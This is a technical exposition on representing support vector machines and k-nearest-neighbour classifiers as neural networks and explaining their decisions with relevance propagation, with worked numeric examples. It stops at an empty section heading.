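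$$z_{ij}=(x-m_{ij})\cdot w_{ij},\qquad h_j=\operatorname{rmax}^q_{i\in C_+}\{z_{ij}\},\qquad g(x)=\operatorname{rmin}^q_{j\in C_-}\{h_j\}$$

with the same weight vectors $w_{ij}=2(u_i-u_j)$ and midpoints $m_{ij}=\frac12(u_i+u_j)$ as in the support vector network. The bias $b_{ij}$ is gone because every neighbour has one vote.

For $k=1$, the pooling layers take an ordinary maximum and minimum. A support vector machine without an offset approaches this network as $\gamma$ grows while its weights stay fixed, because the soft pooling becomes ordinary pooling and the biases shrink to zero. With a very large $\gamma$, it classifies almost like a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier on its support vectors.

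Bley and colleagues prove that $f$ and $g$ have the same sign. They write out the proof from the vote to the distances. The converse follows by swapping the classes, since one of the two has to win the vote.

Unlike the vote, $g$ is continuous, because the $q$-th smallest of several continuous functions is continuous. It also has a gradient at almost every input. As long as the same two examples stay in $q$-th place, $g$ equals that pair's detection unit, and its gradient is the pair's weight vector. The gradient can change abruptly only where another example takes over $q$-th place. Gradient × Input therefore gives usable numbers on $g$, whereas it gives zero for every feature on the original vote.

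The losing class has at most $q-1$ members among the $k$ nearest neighbours, so its deciding example is never one of them. A display of these neighbours therefore always leaves that example out.

The rewritten score $g$ does not measure how large the majority was. If three positive examples lie at squared distance 1 and all the negative ones at 1.1, the vote with $k=3$ is unanimous, but $g$ is only 0.1. A two-to-one vote can have a much larger $g$.

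With 1,000 training examples split evenly between the classes, the network has 250,000 detection units. Barceló and colleagues describe the same positive region as a union of polyhedra (regions with flat sides), which can be a far larger representation. It has one polyhedron for each choice of $q$ positive examples and up to $q-1$ negative examples that may be closer. Their upper bound on the number of polyhedra is $n^{2k}$, which is $10^{18}$ for $n=1{,}000$ and $k=3$. Ranked pooling avoids listing the polyhedra because sorting the distances finds the relevant examples for each input.

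### A vote among six examples

Take $k=3$ and the input $x=(1,1)$. The squared distances to the six training examples are:

| Class | Nearest | Second nearest | Third nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | (2, 1): 1 | (2, 2): 2 | (4, 1): 9 |
| Negative | (1, 2.2): 1.44 | (−1, 1): 4 | (1, −2): 9 |

The three nearest examples overall are $(2,1)$, $(1,2.2)$ and $(2,2)$, so the positive class wins by two votes to one and $f(x)=1$. Since $q=2$, the deciding pair is the second-nearest example of each class, $(2,2)$ and $(-1,1)$, and $g(x)=4-2=2$.

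The network computes the same number with its nine detection units. Each row below is for one negative example, and the last column is the output of the ranked maximum.

| Negative example | Paired with (2, 1) | Paired with (2, 2) | Paired with (4, 1) | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.2) | 0.44 | −0.56 | −7.56 | −0.56 |
| (−1, 1) | 3 | 2 | −5 | 2 |
| (1, −2) | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The ranked minimum then takes the second smallest value in the last column, which is 2. This value comes from the unit with weight vector $(6,2)$ and midpoint $(0.5,1.5)$, where $(0.5,-0.5)\cdot(6,2)=2$.

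Moving the input along the first feature shows the difference between the two scores:

| Input $x$ | Vote $f(x)$ | $g(x)$ | Slope of $g$ in the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1) | −1 | −0.4 | 6 |
| (0.7, 1) | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| (2.5, 1) | 3 | 10 | 2 |

The vote jumps from −1 to 1 at the decision boundary, where the first feature is $\frac23$, and is flat on both sides. The rewritten score passes smoothly through zero. Its slope drops to 2 in the last row because $(1,-2)$ replaces $(-1,1)$ as the second-nearest negative example.

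### Ties, even $k$ and small classes

Bley and colleagues state that $f$ and $g$ agree in sign for all inputs, which is slightly too strong. Their proof assumes that exactly $k$ examples lie within distance $d_k(x)$, but their formula for $f$ counts every example at that distance. *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Distance-Based Classifiers* (2021) defines the neighbourhood in the same way and notes that it can have more than $k$ members.

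Suppose that $k=3$, with two positive examples at distance 1 and three negative ones at distance 2. The formula counts all five and gives $f=2-3=-1$, while $g=4-1=3$. Barceló and colleagues let exactly $k$ examples vote, and with their tie rule the classifier is positive if and only if $g\ge 0$. The network therefore reproduces the classifier for every input, provided that a score of zero counts as positive.

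With Euclidean distance and distinct training examples, ties occur only on a limited number of flat surfaces, and an input of continuous measurements rarely lies on one. Identical examples with opposite labels cause more trouble. The weight vector of such a pair is zero, and so is its output for every input. If $k=1$, $g$ is zero throughout the region where this pair is nearest, and there is nothing to attribute to the features.

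When $k$ is even, votes can tie, and ties can be very common. Barceló and colleagues give an example with one feature and $k=2$ in which odd numbers are positive examples and even numbers are negative, so ties arise everywhere.

Bley and colleagues cover only odd $k$, but the growing ball also works when the two classes need different numbers of votes. Suppose the positive class wins if it has at least $p$ of the $k$ votes. This happens exactly when the negative class has at most $k-p$, so the comparison is between the $p$-th nearest positive example and the $(k-p+1)$-th nearest negative one. The network becomes

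$$g(x)=\operatorname{rmin}^{\,k-p+1}_{j\in C_-}\big\{\operatorname{rmax}^{\,p}_{i\in C_+}\{z_{ij}\}\big\}$$

For $k=4$, with draws going to the negative class, $p$ is 3, so the third-nearest positive example has to be closer than the second-nearest negative one. The same formula covers votes with a threshold other than one half. *Theoretical Analyses of Cross-Validation Error and Voting in Instance-Based Learning* describes a rule in which the positive class needs more than a fraction $t$ of the votes. With $k=5$ and $t=0.3$, two positive votes are enough, so the second-nearest positive example has to be closer than the fourth-nearest negative one.

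For an ordinary majority vote, each class needs at least $q$ training examples. Bley and colleagues used $k=25$ on two of their datasets, which makes $q=13$. A class with only 12 examples could never win the vote, and it would have no 13th distance for the network to compare.

### More classes and weighted votes

With $k=1$, Barceló and colleagues reduce any number of classes to two by merging all the classes except the winning one into a single rival class, which leaves the decision unchanged. *Geometric-analytical Generation of Counterfactuals for Prototype-based Classifiers* (Kaden, Reuss and Villmann, 2026) instead explains why an input belongs to one class rather than a particular other class, for classifiers that store a few representative points per class. The method compares the nearest stored point overall with the nearest stored point of the chosen rival class. The corresponding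 detection unit would be zero on the flat surface halfway between these two points.

For larger $k$, merging the rival classes produces a different classifier from the one being explained, because a class can win with less than half of the votes. Let $k=5$, and let the nearest examples, in order of distance, belong to the classes A, A, B, C, D, B and B. Class A wins with two votes out of five, but it would lose to a merged rival class with three. Dropping C and D and voting again also produces a different classifier, because the five nearest examples are then A, A, B, B and B, and class B wins.

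The ranked network also does not cover votes in which closer neighbours count for more. Suppose $k=3$ and each vote is weighted by one over the squared distance. A negative example at distance 0.5 then outweighs two positive ones at distance 1, by 4 to 2. The ranked network would use the second-nearest negative example, which is farther away than both positive ones, and choose the positive class.

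One kind of weighted vote can be rewritten as a network of linear units. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes kernel classifiers, in which every training example votes with a weight that depends on its distance from the input. If the weight is a Gaussian kernel, the vote has the same form as a support vector machine with equal weights and no offset, so the network with soft pooling applies. This no longer works if only the $k$ nearest examples vote, because the soft pools change abruptly whenever one example replaces another, and if all $k$ neighbours are positive, the negative pool is empty and the score is infinite.

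### Which distances give linear units

A vote depends only on the order of the distances, so any increasing function of the distance gives the same decisions. This allows more freedom than a support vector machine does. For example, the distance in the Laplacian kernel kept the support vector machine from having linear units, but in a vote one can square that distance. The detection units are linear if some increasing function of the distance is the sum of a term linear in $x$ and a term that is the same for every training example, which cancels within each pair.

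| Distance | Linear units? | Weight of feature $s$ in the unit for $u_i$ and $u_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Yes | $2(u_{is}-u_{js})$ |
| Mahalanobis | Yes | $s$-th entry of $2Q(u_i-u_j)$ |
| Hamming, on features that are 0 or 1 | Yes | $2(u_{is}-u_{js})$ |
| Cosine, with training examples of length 1 | Yes | $2(u_{is}-u_{js})$ |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from $x$ to $u$ | Yes | $\log(u_{is}/u_{js})$ |
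| Manhattan | No | 2 or −2 between $u_{is}$ and $u_{js}$, 0 outside |

Bley and colleagues prove the Euclidean case. For the Mahalanobis distance, the cancellation is the same as in the support vector network. Kaden and colleagues also give the flat separating surface for any distance that comes from an inner product, including the Mahalanobis distance.

The Hamming distance is the number of features on which two examples differ. If every feature is 0 or 1, it equals the squared Euclidean distance, because each difference adds exactly 1 to both, so the network stays the same. Barceló and colleagues derive a simple form of the comparison and use it to pass the problem to a logic solver. Of two training examples, the input is closer to the one it matches on more than half of the features where the two differ. Hamming distances are whole numbers, so ties are much more common than with continuous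 measurements.

Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the vectors. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is $2-2\,x\cdot u$, so both distances give the same neighbours. Only the training examples need to have length 1, because the length of $x$ multiplies all the products $x\cdot u$ by the same positive number, which does not change their order.

A nearest-neighbour vote can also use asymmetric Bregman divergences, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_s x_s\log(x_s/u_s)$, which compares lists of proportions. The term $\sum_s x_s\log x_s$ is the same for every training example, so it cancels when two examples are compared. Nielsen and colleagues include this divergence among those with flat boundaries. Swapping $x$ and $u$ gives units that are linear in $\log x_s$ instead of $x_s$, which agrees with the result in *Bregman Power Divergences* that reversed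 divergences have flat boundaries only after a change of coordinates. An explanation of the decision would then have to use the logarithms of the features.

Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences, $\sum_s|x_s-u_s|$. Feature $s$ contributes $|x_s-u_{js}|-|x_s-u_{is}|$ to the comparison between examples $u_i$ and $u_j$. As Barceló and colleagues show, this contribution changes only while $x_s$ lies between the two examples' values. A feature can therefore have zero slope even though it contributes heavily to the decision. In the six-point example, $(2,2)$ and $(-1,1)$ are both at Manhattan distance 2 from $(1,1)$, so the vote that the positive class won is now tied.

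Such ties can fill whole regions. In Manhattan distance, the points $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$ are equally far from every input whose first feature is at least 2 and whose second is at most 0. *On Bisectors in Normed Planes* (2014) shows that this happens with many distances in the plane. For some pairs of points, the equally distant inputs form two cones joined by a curve.

Applying an increasing function to the Manhattan distance cannot repair this, because the bent boundary between the two examples stays where it is. Few other distances that come from a norm (a way of assigning lengths to vectors) would work either. *Is it possible to determine a point lying in a simplex* (2015) gives a theorem that, in three or more dimensions, if the set of equally distant inputs lies between two parallel flat surfaces for every pair of points, the norm must be Euclidean, in a sense that includes Mahalanobis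 distances. A network can still represent a vote with Manhattan distance, since each $|x_s-u_s|$ is the larger of two linear functions, but it needs an extra layer before the pairs, and the flat stretches remain.

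## What the hidden units represent

A detection unit divides the input space in two with a flat surface. In the nearest-neighbour network, this surface is the plane halfway between a positive and a negative example, at a right angle to the line joining them. The unit's output is zero on the plane, positive on the positive example's side and negative on the other.

The size of the output depends on how far apart the two examples are. Let $D=\|u_i-u_j\|$ be that distance, and let $t_{ij}(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the plane, with a minus sign on the negative example's side. The weight vector $2(u_i-u_j)$ has length $2D$, so

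$$z_{ij}=2D\cdot t_{ij}(x)$$

An input half a unit beyond the plane gives an output of 1 if the examples are 1 unit apart, and 10 if they are 10 units apart. A large output therefore doesn't necessarily mean the input is far from the plane. The pooling layers need this scaling because they compare $z_{ij}$, a difference between two squared distances, across pairs.

In a support vector machine, the weights shift the plane without turning it. It moves from the midpoint towards the example with the smaller weight, by

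$$\frac{1}{2\gamma D}\left|\log\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}\right|$$

In the machine with three support vectors, the pair $(2,0)$ and $(0,0)$ has weights 1 and 2, which puts the plane at $x_1=1.17$ instead of at the midpoint, $x_1=1$. The shift can move the plane past the lighter example. For example, if $\gamma=1$, the weights are 2 and 1, and the examples are 0.5 apart, the plane shifts by 0.69, but the lighter example is only 0.25 from the midpoint. Both examples are then on the same side of the plane, and the comparison favours the heavier one even at the lighter one's position.

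### The pooling layers as logic

For $k=1$, the pooling layers take an ordinary maximum and then an ordinary minimum. The final output is positive when every maximum has at least one positive input. The network therefore chooses the positive class when, for every negative example, some positive example is closer to $x$.

With distances, the order of "every" and "some" doesn't matter, although it does in most statements of this form. For example, every door may have some key that opens it without there being one key that opens every door. But if every negative example is farther from the input than some positive example, then the nearest positive example is closer than all the negative ones. This corresponds to the fact that swapping the two pooling layers leaves $g$ unchanged. Kauffmann and colleagues similarly interpret a minimum over clusters as meaning that a point belongs to a cluster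 if it can be ruled out of all the others.

Ranked pooling loosens both parts of the statement. The $q$-th largest $z_{ij}$ for a negative example is positive when at least $q$ positive examples are closer than that example. The $q$-th smallest of these results is positive when at most $q-1$ negative examples fail this condition. So the positive class wins if at least $q$ positive examples are closer than each negative example, with at most $q-1$ exceptions among the negative examples. In the vote among six examples, the negative example $(1,2.2)$ failed because only $(2,1)$ was closer, but $q$ was 2, which allows one failure, so the positive class still won.

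Soft pooling adds up evidence, so "some" and "every" no longer describe it exactly. For a support vector machine without an offset, the exponential of a detection unit is a ratio of weighted similarities:

$$e^{\gamma z_{ij}}=\frac{\alpha_i\,e^{-\gamma\|x-u_i\|^2}}{\alpha_j\,e^{-\gamma\|x-u_j\|^2}}$$

The second-layer unit $h_j$ is positive when these ratios add up to more than 1 over all $i$, meaning that the positive support vectors together outweigh the negative support vector $u_j$. The machine can still classify an input as negative when every $h_j$ is positive, because the negative support vectors can outweigh the positive ones when added together. For example, a machine with one feature and $\gamma=0.5$ might have a positive support vector at 0 and negative ones at −1 and 1, all with weight 1. At $x=0$, the similarity to the positive support vector is 1 and the similarity to each negative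 one is 0.61. Both second-layer units equal 1, but the negative similarities add up to 1.21, so $g=-0.39$ and the machine classifies the input as negative.

The logical reading is therefore most useful when one support vector in each class dominates its pool. When many support vectors contribute, it reduces to the statement that one class's kernel sum is larger than the other's, which was already clear from the original formula.

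### Large γ and Voronoi cells

The Voronoi cell of an example is the set of inputs that are closer to that example than to any other. As *Bounds for the VC Dimension of 1NN Prototype Sets* (2019) explains, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each cell the label of its example. The decision boundary consists of the walls between cells of opposite classes, and each wall is part of the plane halfway between the two examples whose cells it separates.

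Most pairs may form no part of the decision boundary. If ten positive examples lie to the left of ten negative ones on a line, there are 100 pairs, but only the closest pair forms the boundary. Other pairs can still determine $g$ at inputs away from the boundary, wherever their members are the positive and negative examples nearest to the input.

A support vector machine with fixed weights and no offset approximates a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier on its support vectors, with an error that depends on $\gamma$. Let $a$ and $A$ be the smallest and largest weights, and $n$ the number of support vectors in the larger class. Soft pooling contributes at most $\frac1\gamma\log n$ to the difference between $g$ and the 1-nearest-neighbour score, and the weights contribute at most $\frac1\gamma\log(A/a)$, so the total difference is at most $\frac1\gamma\log(nA/a)$. The two classifiers agree wherever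 the squared distances to the nearest positive and nearest negative support vectors differ by more than this bound. With 100 support vectors per class and weights that vary by a factor of ten, the bound is 0.007 for $\gamma=1{,}000$ and 0.69 for $\gamma=10$.

Bley and colleagues rescaled their data so that the median distance between training examples was 1. Cross-validation then chose values of $\gamma$ between 0.01 and 10. At these values the bound is not small compared with typical squared distances, so the Voronoi picture is at best a rough approximation of the support vector machines they explained.

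*A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Distance-Based Classifiers* shows how the boundary of a kernel classifier changes with $\gamma$ when all examples of a class have the same weight. The examples lie in a square with sides of length 2. The boundary is almost straight at $\gamma = 0.04$, curved at $\gamma = 6.25$, and close to the jagged line of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule at $\gamma = 2{,}500$. Only some of the examples contribute to that line, and the paper compares them to support vectors.

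Retraining the machine at each new $\gamma$ can lead to a very different limit. Keerthi and Lin's *Asymptotic Behaviors of Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernel* analyses ordinary machines with an offset and a fixed cap $C$. As the kernel narrows, the machine assigns almost the whole space to the class with more training examples. If $C$ is large enough, small regions around the other class's examples are still assigned to that class. With 11 examples in one class and 7 in the other, the offset approaches $(11-7)/18\approx0.22$, which decides the class wherever the similarities have vanished. The offset's virtual support vector is at distance zero from every input, so once the correction for its weight becomes negligible, no real support vector is close enough to outweigh it.

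If the machine is retrained without an offset, the condition $\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell y_\ell=0$ disappears from the training problem. As the similarity between different examples goes to zero, training then maximises $\alpha_\ell-\frac12\alpha_\ell^2$ separately for each example, so all the weights approach 1, or $C$ if $C$ is smaller. Every training example becomes a support vector, and the machine approaches a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier on the full training set.

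### Which examples carry a decision

Before attributing anything to features, one can look at how much each pair affects $g$. In a support vector network without an offset, a small change in $z_{ij}$ changes $g$ by $p_i\,p_j$ times as much, where

$$p_i=\frac{\alpha_i\,e^{-\gamma\|x-u_i\|^2}}{P(x)},\qquad p_j=\frac{\alpha_j\,e^{-\gamma\|x-u_j\|^2}}{N(x)}$$

These are the two support vectors' shares of the kernel sums for their own classes. With the settings Bley and colleagues recommend, their method divides $g$ among the pairs in the same proportions.

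In the three-point machine, the pair containing $(2,0)$ has a 98% share at $x=(1.5,0.5)$, and the pair containing $(0,2)$ has 2%. At $(1,1)$ each has half. In the nearest-neighbour network, the deciding pair has the entire share. A pair's share is the product of its two support vectors' shares, so with 200 positive and 300 negative support vectors, 500 individual shares can be read instead of 60,000 pair shares without losing information.

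The shares add up to 1 within each class however far that class is from $x$, so a negative support vector can have a share of 99% just because the other negative ones are even farther away. Its distance from $x$, or its term in the original kernel sum, shows whether it had much influence on the decision.

A pair can also be a useful unit of explanation outside these networks. Blachnik, Kordos and Dąbrowski (2025), in *Prototype-pairs Decomposition for Extracting Simple and Meaningful Rules*, choose a few representative points (prototypes) for each class. They group the training examples by their nearest positive and nearest negative prototype, drop groups that are too small or one-sided, and train a small decision tree for each remaining pair. On six datasets, they kept between 6 and 33 pairs. The method's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of a single large decision tree's, and its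 trees were three to six levels deep instead of about nine. This is evidence that a modest number of pairs can divide a complicated boundary into simpler parts, although the trees are new models and don't explain an existing classifier.

In *Random Voronoi Networks*, Verma, Mateo-Bernardó and colleagues (2026) inspected pairs of training images directly. They used the same linear comparisons between training examples, set the values on one side of each plane to zero, and trained a linear classifier on the results, which was 91% accurate on images of handwritten digits. For individual test images, they displayed the pair that contributed most to the predicted class and the difference between its two images. In the displayed examples, one member of the pair often showed the same digit as the test image. They did not test whether such pairs help people understand a decision.

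### Other layouts for the same computation

The first layer could compute something simpler than a comparison of two examples. The table lists four layouts for a support vector machine with 200 positive and 300 negative support vectors and no offset.

| First-layer unit | Number of units | Slope of a unit | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian similarity to one support vector | 500 | Changes with $x$ | $f$ |
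| Squared distance to one support vector | 500 | Changes with $x$ | $g$ |
| Linear function for one support vector | 500 | $2u_\ell$ | $g$ |
| Linear function for one pair | 60,000 | $2(u_i-u_j)$ | $g$ |

The first row is the radial basis function network. *Comparing Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernels to Radial Basis Function Classifiers* (Schoelkopf, Sung and colleagues, 2004) treats these networks as a special case of support vector machines in which training automatically determines the centres of the bumps. The second row is the "naive" layout of Kauffmann and colleagues. The gradient of a squared distance is $2(x-u_\ell)$, which points away from the support vector, so its direction depends on the input. Kauffmann and colleagues objected that such units no longer detect particular directions in the input space. They also suggested that the larger number of units in the pair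 layout might allow a more detailed analysis.

Linear units alone don't require pairs, as the third row shows. But the weights $2u_\ell$ depend on where zero lies on each feature's scale. A support vector with a temperature of 20 °C has a weight of 40 for that feature, but about 586 if the same temperature is in kelvin. The weight for a pair at 20 °C and 15 °C is 10 on both scales. The extra units provide a direction that contrasts the two classes and doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero.

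Random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, approximate a kernel machine with less computation. They replace the kernel with a sum of cosines, each applied to a linear function with a randomly drawn direction, and the user chooses how many to draw. Because the resulting network approximates $f$, it can classify points near the boundary differently, and its directions do not belong to any training examples. Verma and colleagues found that their pair features gave better overall predictions than random Fourier features on a collection of tabular datasets, but they did not test explanations in this comparison.

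Networks that carry out nearest-neighbour rules are much older than attempts to explain them. Murphy (1990), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification perceptrons*, built a three-layer network directly from the training examples, without a training algorithm. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe a related construction by Bose and others. The first hidden layer implements the planes of a Voronoi diagram, the second combines them into cells, and the output unit combines the cells into classes. Planes between cells of the same class can be left out. In their illustration, 17 planes separate the two classes, though they estimate that three or four hidden units would probably be enough.

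The network in *Implementing the k-nearest neighbour rule via a neural network* (Chen, Nixon and Damper, 1995) uses feedback to select the $k$ neighbours one after another. Verma and colleagues' network computes an exact vote without feedback. For each training example, it counts how many others are closer to the input. An example is among the $k$ nearest if at most $k-1$ others are closer. Because the network also compares examples of the same class, it needs $N(N-1)$ comparisons for $N$ examples, or 249,500 for $N=500$.

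These networks reproduce a classifier's decisions, but an output that is constant within each Voronoi cell is no easier to attribute to input features than the original vote, which is also constant there. The network of Bley and colleagues avoids this problem because its pooling layers pass on the size of each comparison as well as its sign.

The number of pairs in a support vector network also depends on how noisy the data are. Steinwart's *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines* shows that, for the standard machine with a Gaussian kernel, the fraction of training examples that become support vectors tends to twice the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. If that rate is 10%, 10,000 training examples lead to about 2,000 support vectors, or a million pairs if the classes are evenly split. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all 10,000 examples, which makes 25 million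 pairs.

Using fewer examples or comparisons saves computation but generally changes the classifier. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest replacing the examples with a smaller set of representative points, and used ten per class in an experiment with handwritten digits. Verma and colleagues compare each example with only $H$ randomly chosen others. If they keep all $N$ examples, the expected number counted among the $k$ nearest is $Nk/(H+1)$, provided that $H\ge k-1$. For $N=500$, $k=1$ and $H=49$, about ten examples are counted as the single nearest neighbour. Exact attribution doesn't require this sampling, because the sum over pairs splits into one sum for each class.

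## Passing the decision back to the input features

Layer-wise relevance propagation goes through the rewritten network from output to input. It first divides the score $g(x)$ among the pairs of opposite-class examples, then divides each pair's share among the features. Features with positive shares support the positive class. If the classifier chose the negative class, the features with negative shares support the decision.

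LRP normally loses no relevance as it works back through the network. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) call this the conservation principle in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*. The rules that Bley and colleagues designed for distance-based classifiers follow this principle in the pooling layers but generally break it in the linear layer.

### Sharing the score among the pairs

For a support vector machine, each pair receives a share of $g$ that depends on two weights:

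$$R_{ij}=p_i\,p_j\,g(x),\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{\beta z_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'}e^{\beta z_{i'j}}},\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{-\beta h_j}}{\sum_{j'}e^{-\beta h_{j'}}}$$

The parameter $\beta>0$ is called the stiffness. A very large $\beta$ gives nearly the whole score to a single pair, and a $\beta$ near zero spreads it evenly. The weight $p_i$ does not depend on $j$, because $z_{ij}=d_j-d_i$ and so the factor $e^{\beta d_j}$ cancels, leaving $p_i=e^{-\beta d_i}/\sum_{i'}e^{-\beta d_{i'}}$. When $\beta=\gamma$, each of the two weights is an example's share of the kernel sum for its class.

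The exponential weights come from deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. It approximates each unit's relevance by a first-order expansion around a root point, where the relevance is zero, and gives each of the unit's inputs its own term in the expansion. Kauffmann and colleagues applied this to the soft minimum in their 2019 work on clustering. Subtracting the same amount from every input lowers the soft minimum by that amount, so subtracting the output $g$ from every input gives a root point. The slopes are the same at both points because they depend only on the differences between the inputs. If $\beta=\gamma$, these slopes are the weights $p_j$, and each input's term is $p_j\,g$. The slopes add up to 1, so no relevance is lost.

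A simpler rule would share relevance among the units in proportion to their outputs, as LRP often does in layers that add those outputs. In a soft minimum, this would give the most relevance to the unit with the largest output, which has the least influence on the result.

In a nearest-neighbour network, a single pair determines $g$. Bley and colleagues share the score evenly over a band of ranks, although the direct equivalent would be to give all of it to that pair. The band contains the examples from rank $q-\kappa$ to rank $q+\kappa$ in each class, each with a weight of $1/(2\kappa+1)$. With $k=5$ and $\kappa=1$, for example, it contains the second-, third- and fourth-nearest examples of each class, and each of the nine resulting pairs receives a ninth of $g$. Ranks start at 1, so $\kappa$ can be at most $q-1=(k-1)/2$. At that maximum, the band consists of the $k$ nearest examples of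 each class.

Widening the band makes the attributions smoother. With $\kappa=0$, they can jump when a different example takes $q$-th place. With a wider band, such a swap replaces only one of several equally weighted examples.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, treat shares of relevance like probabilities, except that the shares can be negative. In their terms, $p_ip_j$ is a joint share, and the share of $u_i$ among the pairs that contain $u_j$ is $p_i$ for every $u_j$. The two classes' weights therefore behave like independent random variables, which is why the later calculation takes little compute.

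### From pairs to features

The relevance $p_i\,p_j\,g(x)$ is a complicated function of $x$, because all three factors depend on it. Bley and colleagues approximate it near the input by

$$\hat R_{ij}=[p_i\,p_j]\,z_{ij}$$

where the brackets mean that the weights keep the values they have at $x$. The pair's own output $z_{ij}$ takes the place of $g$, and this makes the expression linear. The approximation works best when one pair dominates, or when examples of the same class are close together and the two classes are far apart. In a nearest-neighbour network, holding the weights constant is exact for small changes in the input, since they change only when an example enters or leaves the band.

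Replacing $g$ by $z_{ij}$ can change the sign of a pair's relevance. In the three-point machine at $x=(1.5,0.5)$, the pair containing $(0,2)$ has a relevance of $0.018\times1.325\approx0.024$ before the replacement. Its own output is −2.693, so the approximation changes its relevance to −0.048. The negative sign is reasonable because that comparison favours the negative class.

A linear function is easy to divide among features once there is a reference point, because each feature contributes its weight times its distance from that point. Gradient-based methods, occlusion and Shapley values all agree on this for a single linear unit. Bley and colleagues put the reference point at $\eta\,m_{ij}$, on the line between zero and the pair's midpoint, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Adding up all the pairs gives the attribution

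$$\mathcal E_\eta(x)=\sum_{i\in C_+}\sum_{j\in C_-}p_i\,p_j\,(x-\eta\,m_{ij})\odot w_{ij}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

One of the rules in Montavon and colleagues uses a different reference point, the point nearest to $x$ at which the unit is zero. This divides the output in proportion to the squared weights. In the vote among six examples, the deciding pair is $(2,2)$ and $(-1,1)$, with an output of 2 and a weight vector of $(6,2)$. The nearest-point rule divides the 2 into 1.8 and 0.2, and the midpoint divides it into 3 and −1. The nearest-point rule never gives a feature the opposite sign to the pair's output. Montavon and colleagues wanted this for image classifiers, where they assumed that no pixel counts against the detected object. When two examples are compared, though, the minus sign is informative. Here the second feature gets −1 because the input matches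 the negative example exactly on that feature and differs from the positive one by 1.

### The two ends of the range

At $\eta=0$ the midpoints disappear from the formula. The weights of each class add up to 1, so the double sum splits into two single sums:

$$\mathcal E_0(x)=x\odot 2\Big(\sum_i p_i\,u_i-\sum_j p_j\,u_j\Big)$$

When $\beta=\gamma$, the expression after $\odot$ is the gradient of $g$, so this end of the range gives Gradient × Input on the rewritten score. Kauffmann and colleagues also used zero as the reference point for the linear layers of their clustering networks, but warned that this point can be far from the data.

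At $\eta=1$ the reference point is the midpoint itself. For feature $s$, one pair contributes

$$2(u_{is}-u_{js})\Big(x_s-\frac{u_{is}+u_{js}}{2}\Big)=(x_s-u_{js})^2-(x_s-u_{is})^2$$

and the sum over all pairs again splits by class:

$$\mathcal E_{1,s}(x)=\sum_j p_j\,(x_s-u_{js})^2-\sum_i p_i\,(x_s-u_{is})^2$$

The explanation can be understood without knowing about neural networks. A feature counts for the positive class if, on that feature, the input differs more from the relevant negative examples than from the relevant positive ones. The 2018 method of Kauffmann and colleagues for outlier detectors similarly divides each support vector's relevance among the features, in proportion to the squared difference between the input and the support vector on each feature.

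The formula for $\mathcal E_\eta$ is linear in $\eta$, so every other setting is a mixture of the two ends:

$$\mathcal E_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\mathcal E_0+\eta\,\mathcal E_1$$

Computing an exact attribution therefore doesn't require listing the pairs. Bley and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as two evaluations of the original classifier, one to find the distances and weights and one to form the weighted sums. By comparison, Shapley sampling with ten random orders on a 784-pixel image takes about 7,840 evaluations.

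Adding the same constant to a feature in every example and in the input leaves $\mathcal E_1$ unchanged, because it contains only differences, but changes $\mathcal E_0$ and every mixture that includes it. Bley and colleagues shift each feature to have an average of zero before training, so that their zero point is an average input.

### Both examples completed

In the three-point machine at $x=(1.5,0.5)$, the positive support vectors $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ have weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and the only negative support vector, $(0,0)$, has a weight of 1. The gradient of $g$ is $(3.93,0.07)$. Multiplying it by the input gives

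$$\mathcal E_0=(5.89,\;0.04)$$

For the other end, the squared differences from the negative support vector are $(2.25,0.25)$. The weighted squared differences from the positive ones are $0.982\times(0.25,0.25)+0.018\times(2.25,2.25)\approx(0.29,0.29)$. Subtracting gives

$$\mathcal E_1=(1.96,\;-0.04)$$

Both $\mathcal E_0$ and $\mathcal E_1$ attribute the decision almost entirely to the first feature. The second feature's contribution changes sign between them because its value of 0.5 is above zero but below 1, the second coordinate of the midpoint between $(0,2)$ and $(0,0)$. If both features were measured from an origin 10 units lower, $\mathcal E_0$ would become about $(45.2,0.76)$ and $\mathcal E_1$ would stay the same.

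In the vote among six examples at $x=(1,1)$, $\kappa=0$ leaves only the deciding pair. At $\eta=1$, the squared differences are $(4,0)$ from $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ from $(2,2)$, so the attribution is $(3,-1)$. With $\kappa=1$, the band covers ranks 1 to 3, which here means all six examples:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference from the negative examples | 1.33 | 3.48 |
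| Mean squared difference from the positive examples | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| Attribution with $\kappa=1$ | −2.33 | 3.15 |
| Attribution with $\kappa=0$ | 3 | −1 |

Smoothing has reversed both signs because of the third-nearest example of each class. The positive example $(4,1)$ is 3 units from the input on the first feature, and the negative example $(1,-2)$ is 3 units away on the second. Neither affects the vote or $g$ at this input. Moving $(4,1)$ to $(5,1)$ would change neither score but would lower the first feature's attribution from −2.33 to −4.67.

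A dataset with so few examples is an extreme case. With thousands of examples, the nearest and $k$-th nearest examples of a class are often at similar distances, so averaging over them has less effect. The risk remains where one class is sparse around the input, because the band then includes distant examples of that class.

### Why the attributions need not add up to the score

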